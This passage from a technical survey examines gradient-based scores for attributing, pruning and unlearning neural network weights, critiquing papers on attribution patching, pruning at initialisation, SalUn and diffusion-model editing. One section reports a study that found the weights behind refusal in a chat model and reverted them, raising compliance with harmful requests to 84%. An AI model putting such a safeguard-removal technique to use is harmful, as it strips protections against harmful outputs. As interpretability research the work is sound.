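To find such cases without patching, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

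The correction needs a separate second derivative for each component, which takes at least two backward passes, while measuring the component's exact effect takes one forward pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took about 169 seconds per layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer to measure their effects exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

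### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues check some estimates with exact patches and use the results to correct the rest. This can work because the errors follow a pattern. In what they call a toy example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error. The errors also tended to share a sign within a prompt and to recur across prompts.

For a single prompt, their method patches 256 of a layer's neurons. It first sorts the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, patches eight neurons from each group, and finds the median error of those 64 estimates. It adds this median to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron, then patches the 192 with the largest estimates. If five sampled errors are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 1.5, the median is −0.2, which is close to most of the errors, while the mean is 0.14, which would shift most estimates in the wrong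 direction.

On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from those neurons instead of from a representative sample, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks.

The first-order estimates were already accurate. Their errors added up to 1.4 to 1.8% of the total size of the true effects, and the choice of method made little difference to which ten neurons ranked highest. Syed and colleagues, by contrast, found a weak correlation between estimated and true effects for edges. The models and tasks differed, but the gap may partly arise because replacing one neuron out of 14,336 is a small change and the leading error grows with the square of the change.

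Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. For average effects over many prompts, they cut the error by 75 to 79% on fact recall but raised it by 52% on name completion with Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had mostly measured components on prompts where the estimated effects were large, so the errors used to learn the corrections were probably not typical.

### Removing many weights at once

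Even exact estimates of the effect of removing each weight may not predict the effect of pruning several together. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights, each equal to 1, and its target is 1.2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1.2)² = 0.64. Zeroing either weight alone lowers the loss by 0.6. Adding the two effects predicts that zeroing both would lower it by 1.2, but the loss rises by 0.8.

In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) found the same problem in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Evci zeroed each of the 200 first-layer weights in turn and measured the exact change in loss. Throughout training, about 35% of these single removals lowered the loss. Removing the two weights with the most favourable scores also lowered it. Removing the best ten together lowered the loss early in training, but after about 1,000 steps it raised the loss, sometimes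 by more than removing ten weights at random.

First- and second-order Taylor scores also did badly, but approximation error wasn't the only cause, because exact scores failed too. Evci attributes the rest of the failure to interactions, which grew stronger during training.

Ranking by absolute value worked better, as Molchanov and colleagues had found for feature maps. Evci suggests that a weight with little effect in either direction also has little influence on how much the other weights matter. When 160 of the 200 weights were removed, the simplest rule, removing the smallest weights first, usually raised the loss least and was the most stable.

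The test covered only one layer of a small network, without retraining after the removal. It was also unfair to the second-order scores, because Evci's formula omits the factor of ½ and so doubles the curvature term. The result is good evidence that effects measured one at a time don't sum to the combined effect, but weak evidence that size is the best guide in general.

### Learning a ranking from group ablations

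Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn scores by ablating many components together. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the network with each component's activation blended with its value from another prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the original and 0 replaces it completely.
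4. Measure the loss and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The mask value for component i is σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the logistic function, sᵢ is the component's score and c is the constant that makes the mask values sum to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The components have the same order for every k, so a single ranking gives nested circuits of all sizes, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

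This method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start at zero, so at first every component has the same mask value and the activations lie on the straight line between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent the scores are, on average, a centred form of integrated gradients, with some points on the path weighted more than others. Further training moves the activations off that line by keeping high-scoring components and replacing low-scoring ones, so the gradients increasingly come from partly ablated networks like those the final ranking will produce.

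The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits in four language models, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. In the paper's own tests on the benchmark, it also beat gradient times input, integrated gradients and expected gradients.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The benchmark measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour it far more strongly than the model does, perhaps because the ablations remove components that favour other answers. Such circuits perform the task well but don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often a circuit gives the right answer, with more emphasis on small circuits. On this measure, their method sometimes scored higher than integrated gradients and sometimes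 slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

Arora and colleagues then scored weights. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during later training, so they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the base model it came from. The mask blended the two versions of each row of weights, and the training signal was a judge model's rating of how fully the blended model answered harmful requests. They restored the highest-scoring 1% of the chat model's weights to their base values and, for comparison, did the same with rows chosen by expected gradients on the same loss.

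| Version of the model | Compliance with harmful requests | Maths problems (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| 1% restored, expected gradients | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 |
| 1% restored, Matryoshka attribution | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 |

Both rankings found weights that mattered for refusal, but the gradient ranking also picked weights the model needed to follow instructions. Expected gradients also averages gradients over blended models, so the difference suggests that updating the scores during training improved the selection. The main comparison doesn't include a random set of rows, so it doesn't show how much better either ranking was than chance.

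### Why parameter decomposition dropped gradient scores

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components that each do a separate job. Each component has one number for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the original weights. The aim is for the network to need only a few components on any one input.

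The method used gradients to choose which components to keep. If a component's entries are (3, 0) and the derivatives of an output with respect to the two weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the first-order estimate of the component's contribution is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.5. The method kept the k components with the highest scores, ran the network with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

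Errors do more damage here than in a circuit search, because no later patch checks the ranking. If the wrong component gets a high gradient score, the next update can train that component to perform the computation, which raises its score the next time. Braun and colleagues already suspected that gradient scores made their method fragile, especially where a saturated softmax makes the gradients small. They suggested replacing the scores with integrated gradients or learned masks.

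Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dropped the gradient scores in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). They argued that such scores are often poor estimates of causal importance (citing Syed and colleagues) and sometimes fail basic sanity checks (citing Adebayo and colleagues). Neither citation is conclusive, because Syed and colleagues found the estimates good enough to recover circuits, and the plain gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

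A stronger reason is that the decomposition must guarantee that components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination and by any amount, while a gradient describes only small changes to the intact network. As with redundant inputs, two components that do the same job can both have zero gradients, and the method may then select neither.

The new method tests such combinations directly. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, and small networks predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 0 may disappear completely and a piece with g = 1 stays intact. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g, so g should stay high only for pieces that the output depends on. The method still uses gradients for training but no longer uses them as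 scores.

In small models with known components, the new method recovered components within about 1% of their true size, while the earlier method made them about 10% too small. The new method also handled a model with an extra layer, on which the earlier method failed. These results don't show how much the gradient scores contributed to the earlier method's problems, because the new method also removed the need to choose k in advance and used much smaller pieces to save memory. When the two methods split one weight matrix differently, Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the difference to a bad choice of k.

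Random ablations can also miss rare failures. If the output breaks only when ten particular pieces all fall below half strength, and each has g = 0, a random draw triggers the failure about once in 1,000 tries. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a gradient-based search for the permitted ablations that damage the output most. With this version they decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, and used the pieces to manually edit how it predicts emoticons.

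## Gradient-selected weights compared with random weights

Even an accurate score may not be worth computing, because pruning or retraining any other set of the same number of weights might work just as well as using the highest-scoring ones. To check, researchers repeat the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen weights and change nothing else. If the result stays the same, the scores didn't help.

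Random weights can be chosen from the whole network or by shuffling the selection within each layer. Suppose a network has one layer of 100 weights and one of 900, and the scores keep 60 weights from the small layer and 40 from the large one. Choosing 100 weights at random from the whole network keeps about 10 and 90. Shuffling within layers keeps 60 and 40, but at random positions. If shuffling does no harm but choosing from the whole network does, the scores are useful for deciding how many weights to keep in each layer, but not which ones.

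### Shuffling the selection before training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, ran both controls on four methods that prune a network before training. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of weight times gradient. GraSP uses second derivatives to keep the gradient large after pruning. SynFlow, by Tanaka and colleagues, is designed to avoid emptying whole layers. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. The team pruned image classifiers, from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then trained the remaining weights.

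On these networks, shuffling within layers never lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights did not affect accuracy.

The proportion of weights removed from each layer did matter. On ResNet-18, SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights without loss of accuracy, while random pruning of the whole network could remove only 20%. On VGG-16 the figures were 59% and 20%. But different proportions can work about equally well. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in early layers and GraSP removed more than 60%, yet their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

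Frankle and colleagues also inverted the scores, removing the highest-scoring weights and keeping the lowest. This lowered accuracy for every method except GraSP. But inversion reverses the layer proportions too, so the layers SNIP would have pruned least lose the most weights. SNIP's drop in accuracy could therefore come from the changed proportions rather than from losing individually important weights. Shuffling is the cleaner test because it changes only the positions.

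For SynFlow, shuffling sometimes helped. Once SynFlow removes a weight leading out of a unit, the weights leading into that unit lie on fewer paths through the network. Their scores fall, so SynFlow tends to remove them in the next round and eventually removes the whole unit. At the highest pruning level at which a trained ResNet-18 could keep its full accuracy, SynFlow removed 69% of the units. Shuffling which weights were removed within each layer, while keeping the number the same, reduced this to 3.5%.

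The team also tested a fully connected digit classifier, where each first-layer weight connects to one pixel. Shuffling destroyed the digit-shaped pattern that Lee and colleagues had seen in the weights SNIP kept, but it affected accuracy only when few weights remained.

### Random weights in chosen proportions

If only the proportion of weights kept in each layer matters, a program could set the proportions with a formula and pick the weights at random. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* after finding that SNIP and GraSP hardly needed real data. When they computed the scores on images with shuffled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images, accuracy was as good as with scores from real data. The same was true of "lottery tickets", which come from training the full network, keeping its largest weights and resetting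 them to their starting values.

For a ResNet with L layers, their formula makes the share of weights kept in layer l proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

With L = 32, the first layer keeps about 3.5 times the share that the sixteenth does. The final layer is an exception and always keeps 30%. These were the accuracies of ResNet-32 after training:

| How the weights were chosen | CIFAR-10, 90% removed | CIFAR-10, 98% removed | CIFAR-100, 98% removed |
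|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.81 | 87.94 | 47.97 |
| GraSP | 92.79 | 89.21 | 59.25 |
| Lottery tickets | 92.61 | 88.92 | 60.22 |
| At random, in the formula's proportions | 92.97 | 89.10 | 60.11 |
| At random, nearly the same share in every layer | 91.78 | 86.52 | not reported |

The full network reached 94.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.57% on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. SNIP's poor result in the last column is consistent with layer collapse.

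Random selection didn't always win. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GraSP was more accurate than random selection on VGG-19 with 98% of the weights removed (57.08% against 55.87%), but less accurate on ResNet-32 (39.43% against 43.93%). Su and colleagues designed the formula after looking at the layer proportions that SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets had produced, so the scores had supplied useful information about layers.

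Despite these results, individual weights could still matter this early. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a search method whose selections outperform shuffled and inverted versions of them on ResNet-20, especially when few weights remain. The method keeps a similar proportion of weights in each layer to other methods, so the paper attributes the advantage to which individual weights are kept.

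### After training

Which weights are removed matters more once a network has learned something. Frankle and colleagues could remove the smallest 73.8% of a trained ResNet-20's weights and retrain it without losing accuracy. When they shuffled the selection within each layer, the limit fell to 49%.

Results were less clear for SNIP scores on trained networks. Shuffling the scores hurt ResNet-18 substantially, ResNet-20 slightly and VGG-16 hardly at all. This is consistent with gradients carrying less information near a minimum of the loss.

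People often prune large language models without retraining them, so a bad choice of which weights to remove is harder to repair. In *PALS*, Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and measured its perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

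The intact model had a perplexity of 5.33. Removing the smallest weights raised it to 43.05. Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the average size of the activations it receives, raised it only to 12.92. SparseGPT, which uses an approximate inverse Hessian for each layer and adjusts the remaining weights, raised it to 13.45. None of these methods uses the gradient of the model's loss. The large gap between the first method and the other two shows that the choice of weights matters a great deal here.

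Jamshidi and Shvets used gradients only to decide how many weights each layer should lose, and let Wanda choose the weights within it:

| How the layers' shares were set | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Size of the layer's gradient | 47.32 |
| Weight times gradient, summed over the layer | 38.61 |
| At random | 24.37 |
| Equal shares | 12.92 |
| Largest activations in the layer | 10.96 |

Gradients did worse than chance at choosing layer proportions, which was the only thing SNIP had done well when applied before training. Jamshidi and Shvets suggest that gradients can't predict the effect of removing half a layer because they describe the effects of tiny changes.

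This result is somewhat uncertain. The paper says that layers with high importance scores lose fewer weights, but its printed formula gives them a larger share of the pruning. If the program followed the formula when it used gradients, it pruned the supposedly important layers hardest, and the bad result would be evidence that the gradients had identified important layers. The gradient and random rows also come from one run each.

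Researchers still use weight times gradient to prune large models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed whole attention heads and units in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, and trained the model further after each round of pruning. To save memory, they estimated weight times gradient from two small matrices that they trained alongside the frozen weights. They report performance competitive with existing methods on models that include LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. But further training can repair some of the damage from removing the wrong heads or units, so this result is weaker evidence about the scores than a test without further training would be.

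### SalUn's mask against a random one

Unlearning changes the selected weights instead of deleting them. SalUn selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the data to be forgotten. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which half is selected.

The experiments used ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested forgetting one class at a time, with ten classes from each dataset and three random seeds. For each class, every version started from the same trained network and trained it to give wrong labels to the forgotten class and correct labels to the rest. The versions used the same learning rate and number of training passes, and differed only in the mask.

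With SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size or no mask, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0%. But a network can stop naming a class while its activations still separate that class from the others. To check this, Habbati and colleagues averaged the last hidden layer's activations over five images of the forgotten class, then used this average to try to recognise other images of the class. They call the success rate prototype recovery:

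| Version | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Mask from Fisher scores | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the original network scored 94.3%, so unlearning had removed almost nothing by this measure, whichever mask it used.

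### Testing for equivalence

To test whether two masks work equally well, Habbati and colleagues used two one-sided tests, because an ordinary significance test can't establish equivalence and may also find no difference when the data are too noisy. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, just above the 3 to 4 points by which CIFAR-10 recovery varied between seeds. Two masks count as equivalent only if one test rules out a difference of −5 points or less and the other rules out a difference of +5 points or more.

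This amounts to requiring that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lie between −5 and 5. An interval from −2 to 1 would pass, but one from −7 to 5 would fail even though it includes zero.

On CIFAR-10, every comparison between masks was statistically significant (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100, the comparisons between SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask were inconclusive. Recovery varied so much between classes that the test would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. The unlearned networks also scored about the same as the retrained one on CIFAR-100, which left little difference to measure.

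Results were steadier with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise all the classes, including the forgotten one, from the network's activations. The three versions differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. The 5-point margin is too generous for this measure, because on CIFAR-10 the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class was 98.0% with SalUn's mask and 91.8% after retraining, a gap of only 6.2 points. But the differences between the three versions are so small that the conclusion doesn't depend on the margin.

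The high recovery on CIFAR-10 may come partly from how the experiment relabelled the images. With SalUn's mask, the network put 81 to 96% of each forgotten class's test images into one wrong class, always the next in alphabetical order. It classified airplanes as automobiles, for example, and trucks, the last class, as airplanes. The random mask and no mask gave the same pairs. The paper says each wrong label was chosen at random from the other classes, but random labels should not make one wrong class dominate.

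Habbati and colleagues attribute this pattern to the geometry of the network's features. A better explanation would be that the program replaced each label with the next one on the list. That would teach the network to keep the forgotten class's examples together under a new label, which might make the class easy to recover. The comparison between masks is still fair because they all used the same objective, but truly random labels might leave less to recover.

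### Where the gradients are

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to where the gradient is concentrated. ResNet-18 has four main groups of layers and a final layer that computes the class scores. Before masking, the last two groups and the final layer held about 92% of the gradient's "energy" (the sum of its squared entries) on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. On this account, every mask mostly lets through changes to the same part of the network. The activations are consistent with this explanation, since unlearning substantially changed those of the fourth group and left earlier ones largely unchanged.

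The layers with 92% of the gradient's energy also hold about 94% of the network's weights, so they have no more energy than they would if the gradient were spread evenly over all the weights. The energy is somewhat concentrated at the very end of the network, where the fourth group and the final layer have about 75% of the weights and 83% of the energy.

SalUn's mask placed 92% of its selected weights in these late layers, and a random mask would place about 94% there. A simpler explanation is that the two masks divide their selected weights among the layers in nearly the same proportions. In the experiments on pruning before training, selections with the same layer proportions also gave similar results.

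### Do different classes get different masks?

If SalUn finds the weights responsible for a particular class, its masks should differ between classes. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap of two masks as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Two random masks that each select half the weights share, on average, a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so their expected overlap is one third.

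On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes had an average overlap of 0.397. The overlap between the forgotten class's mask and one computed from the retained data was 0.395. On CIFAR-100, these overlaps were 0.405 and 0.400. Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share 57% of their selected weights, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores didn't depend on the class, the masks would be nearly identical. The low overlap could mean that each class has its own weights, or that the scores depend heavily on which images the researchers used. Comparing two masks from separate halves of the same class's images would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

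Without weight decay, the two masks would be identical at an exact minimum of the training loss, so the overlap with the retained data also shows how far these networks are from such a minimum.

The mask from Fisher scores was almost the same as SalUn's, with an overlap of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so its similar recovery is little independent confirmation. Habbati and colleagues also report that SalUn's mask overlaps with random masks exactly as much as expected by chance, but this would be true of any fixed mask.

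### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation directly, Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth group and the final layer, so that only the other 24.8% of the weights could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4% in all 60 runs, which refuted part of the explanation by showing that a network can stop predicting a class without any change to its late weights. The linear probe also detected the class almost as often as before, at 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on CIFAR-100.

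Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 did change, with 59.0% when the late layers were frozen, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's mask and 67.9% before unlearning. The choice of layers can therefore greatly affect this measure. But a low score doesn't mean the class is gone, because the linear probe still recognised it 92.5% of the time after unlearning with SalUn's mask.

### What the comparison leaves open

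The experiment tests forgetting whole classes, using one small classifier and small photographs. Habbati and colleagues say it doesn't challenge SalUn's reported results at the model's output. Those results include Fan and colleagues' test of forgetting random images.

Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, offer some evidence on outputs, using a different unlearning objective. They also made ResNet-18 forget random images, and averaged its differences from a retrained network over four measures of accuracy and privacy. A soft mask, which multiplies each weight's update by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its gradient, did slightly better than SalUn's kind of mask or none:

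| Data to forget | No mask | SalUn's kind of mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

A SalUn-style mask made little difference and was slightly worse than no mask in three of the four settings. The soft mask's advantage may come from taking smaller steps rather than from choosing better weights. For small gradients, its multiplier is about half the gradient's absolute value, so a weight with a gradient of 0.01 makes only 0.5% of its normal step. Tran and Le didn't compare the soft mask with random multipliers of the same sizes.

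Neither team reports experiments on diffusion models, for which Fan and colleagues made their own comparison with a random mask.

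## How weights have been scored in diffusion models

### What the gradient averages over

A training input for a diffusion model is a picture x₀ mixed with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the lowest timesteps to almost 0 at the highest, T, so xₜ ranges from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure noise. Let ε̂(xₜ, t, w) be the network's prediction of the noise. The loss at timestep t is the squared error, averaged over pictures and noise, and the full denoising loss also averages over timesteps:

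Lₜ(w) = E[‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, w)‖²]

L(w) = (1/T) · Σₜ Lₜ(w)

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ E[2 · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂wᵢ]

The derivative of the training loss with respect to a weight is an average over pictures, noise samples and timesteps. Each term in the average multiplies the network's current error at each pixel by how the prediction there responds to the weight, then adds up the products over all the pixels. Opposite effects can cancel across pictures, noise samples or timesteps. At an exact minimum of the training loss, each weight's derivatives must add up to zero over all the timesteps, but they needn't be zero at each timestep.

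The loss also measures the error of one prediction at a time, but generating an image takes many predictions in sequence. A score computed from the loss doesn't include how an early error changes the inputs to later predictions.

A text-to-image model also receives a prompt c, so its prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, c, t, w). Researchers can score weights for one concept by averaging only over pictures and prompts of that concept, or by replacing the loss with another function.

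### Diff-Pruning

Fang, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models*, introduced Diff-Pruning, which removes whole channels to make image generators faster. A channel i with weights wᵢₖ scores

Σₖ | wᵢₖ · Σₜ ∂Lₜ/∂wᵢₖ |

where the inner sum covers only selected timesteps. Because the absolute value applies to each weight separately, two weights with signed scores of 2 and −2 add 4 to the channel's score instead of cancelling. Fang and colleagues chose this because even small changes in the loss can affect the final image. Gradients from different timesteps can still cancel, since the program adds them up before taking the absolute value.

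The method has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and some random noise.
2. Starting from the cleanest timestep, compute the loss and add its gradient to a running total.
3. Stop when the loss falls to a chosen fraction of the highest loss so far.
4. Score the channels and remove the lowest-scoring ones, taking the same percentage from each layer.
5. Train the smaller network further.

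The third step leaves out the noisiest timesteps. When a picture is almost all noise, the noise is easy to predict, so the loss is small. On CIFAR-10, the loss falls to 5% of its maximum by about timestep 250 of 1,000. Fang and colleagues argue that because the loss has converged at these timesteps, its first derivative carries little information about the effect of removing weights. They also argue that adding hundreds of such gradients hides the useful ones.

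This argument has two weaknesses. First, at an exact minimum of the training loss, the kept and dropped timesteps would rank the weights identically, just as the data to forget and the data to remember would for SalUn. Dropping timesteps can help only because real networks and small batches depart from that minimum. Second, the noisy timesteps matter for the image, since Fang and colleagues calculate that an error at one of them carries into all later steps and can change the overall content. They treat the cutoff as a compromise between keeping these timesteps and avoiding their uninformative gradients.

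They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs. They reduced the computation per step by 44%, then trained for 100,000 more steps. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.19 | 6.48 |
| Random channels removed | 5.62 | 6.70 |
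| Smallest weights removed | 5.48 | 7.08 |
| Ordinary Taylor score | 5.56 | 6.64 |
| Diff-Pruning, all timesteps | 5.49 | 6.24 |
| Diff-Pruning, cutoff at 5% of the highest loss | 5.29 | 6.52 |

Dropping the noisy timesteps helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on CelebA-HQ. Random pruning came within 0.5 FID of the best result on both datasets, probably because the extra training repaired much of the damage. Each setting has only one FID score, so it is hard to tell how much of these small differences is due to chance.

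The advantage was larger on ImageNet, where Diff-Pruning cut a model from 401 million weights to 189 million. The model's FID rose from 3.60 to 9.16, compared with 11.18 when the ordinary Taylor score was used, but this test included no comparison with random pruning. On photographs of churches, a pruned network that needed 44% less computation reached an FID of 13.9 after 0.5 million training steps, while the original had reached 10.6 after 4.4 million.

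### Cones

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses weight scores to add a subject to a model. The user supplies a few photographs of the subject, such as a particular cat, so that the model can draw it in new settings. Other methods usually adjust the model's weights, whereas Cones sets a small selection of them to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The loss has two parts. The first is the denoising loss on the photographs, with a prompt such as "A V* cat", where V* is a rare token that the model learns to use as the cat's name. The second is the denoising loss on pictures of other cats, which discourages the model from making every cat look like this one.

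Shrinking a weight slightly lowers this loss if w · ∂L/∂w is positive. Pruning methods usually look for weights whose removal does little harm, whereas Cones looks for weights whose removal should help. As the derivative may change on the way to zero, Cones shrinks the weights gradually and adds up the products:

wᵏ⁺¹ = wᵏ · (1 − ρ · wᵏ · ∂L/∂wᵏ)

score = Σₖ wᵏ · ∂L/∂wᵏ

Here k counts the steps and ρ is a small step size. For example, with ρ = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a derivative of 0.5, the first product is 1 and the weight shrinks to 1.8. If the derivative stays at 0.5, the next product is 0.9, for a total of 1.9. Weights that score above a threshold become zero.

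In practice, Liu and colleagues used a faster version. They gave each weight a switch that started at 1, as in SNIP, and trained the switches by gradient descent for 1,000 steps. A weight's score is how far its switch moved below 1, divided by the step size. Cones is therefore closer to learning a mask than to computing a single gradient. It still extrapolates, because the derivation assumes that the switches stay close to 1, while the final edit sets the chosen ones to 0.

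The search covered only the weights that compute keys and values in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. For one subject it selected about 1.3% of the attention weights. Storing their positions took 1.4 megabytes, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for DreamBooth, which changes all the weights.

Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that can compare pictures and text, to measure how closely the images matched the photographs and the prompts. For one subject, Cones was slightly worse than DreamBooth at matching the photographs (0.725 against 0.731) and better at matching the prompts (0.361 against 0.344). For several subjects, Cones combines the separate selections and searches again within the combined set. With four subjects in one image, it was better than DreamBooth at matching both the photographs (0.653 against 0.597) and the prompts (0.285 against 0.238).

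Even without the second search, combining the selections for a cat and a wooden pot let the model draw both together. In one layer, only 2.42% of the weights selected for either subject were selected for both, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the two separately. But most of this separation follows from the small size of the selections, since two random selections of 1.3% each would share under 1% of their combined weights.

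The choice of weights clearly matters here, since zeroing random weights would be very unlikely to produce a particular cat. But the selected weights may not have represented the cat beforehand. Choosing which weights to delete is a way of training a network, so 1,000 steps on photographs of a cat could teach the model something new.

### SalUn on image generators

SalUn uses the opposite kind of edit, leaving the low-gradient half of the weights fixed and training the rest. For a diffusion model, Fan and colleagues build the mask from the gradient of the denoising loss on pictures of the concept to forget. They then minimise

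E[‖ε̂(xₜ, c′) − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²] + β · L_remain

where c is the concept to forget, c′ is a different one, L_remain is the denoising loss on everything else and β sets its importance. The first term trains the model to respond to a prompt for an airplane, for instance, as it would to a prompt for a car.

They tested SalUn with Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, forgetting one class at a time. Unlearning accuracy is the percentage of images generated from the forgotten class's prompt that a classifier does not recognise as that class. SalUn averaged 99.82%, compared with 99.40% for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the model away from a concept, and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. The average FID for the other classes was 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not.

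These figures show that the whole procedure works well, but not how much the mask contributes. To test that, Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random one on a smaller diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. SalUn's pictures looked better. With the random mask, prompts for the forgotten class, "airplane", gave noisy images, and pictures of several other classes got worse.

The comparison consists of sample images for one forgotten class, with no FID or unlearning accuracy for the random mask. It doesn't show how large the difference is or whether it would hold for other classes and other random masks. The noisy images might also mean that the random mask needed gentler training. Fan and colleagues found that the share of weights updated matters even with gradient-based masks. Updating 90% of the weights made the model forget airplanes but reduced image quality, while updating only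 10% failed to make it forget them.

The result still differs from the finding by Habbati and colleagues that random masks worked about as well as SalUn's in a classifier. The optimiser may explain the difference. Fan and colleagues trained the diffusion model with Adam, which divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients can then move about as far as the others, so the choice of which weights to freeze may matter more. Neither team tested this explanation.

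### Component Attribution for Diffusion Models

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored single weights by how much they help or hinder a concept. Their method, Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD), starts from a function J that measures how strongly the model expresses the concept. It assumes that each weight adds a fixed amount to J, which disappears when the weight becomes zero. An earlier method estimated such amounts by regression, which took 100,000 ablated runs to explain one prediction of an image classifier. CAD uses the first-order estimate instead:

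score of i = wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

For erasing a concept, J is the average squared difference between the noise predictions for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt:

J = E[‖ε̂(xₜ, empty) − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²]

If J is zero, the prompt has no effect. Training pushes the gradient of the denoising loss towards zero, but it does not minimise J, so the gradient of J need not vanish in a trained network.

CAD treats the empty-prompt prediction as a constant when it computes the derivative, although removing a weight can change that prediction too. Suppose a weight of 1 raises both predictions by 1, to 2 for "parachute" and 1 for the empty prompt. J is 1 with or without the weight, but CAD gives the weight a score of 2. So CAD may select weights that the model needs for images in general.

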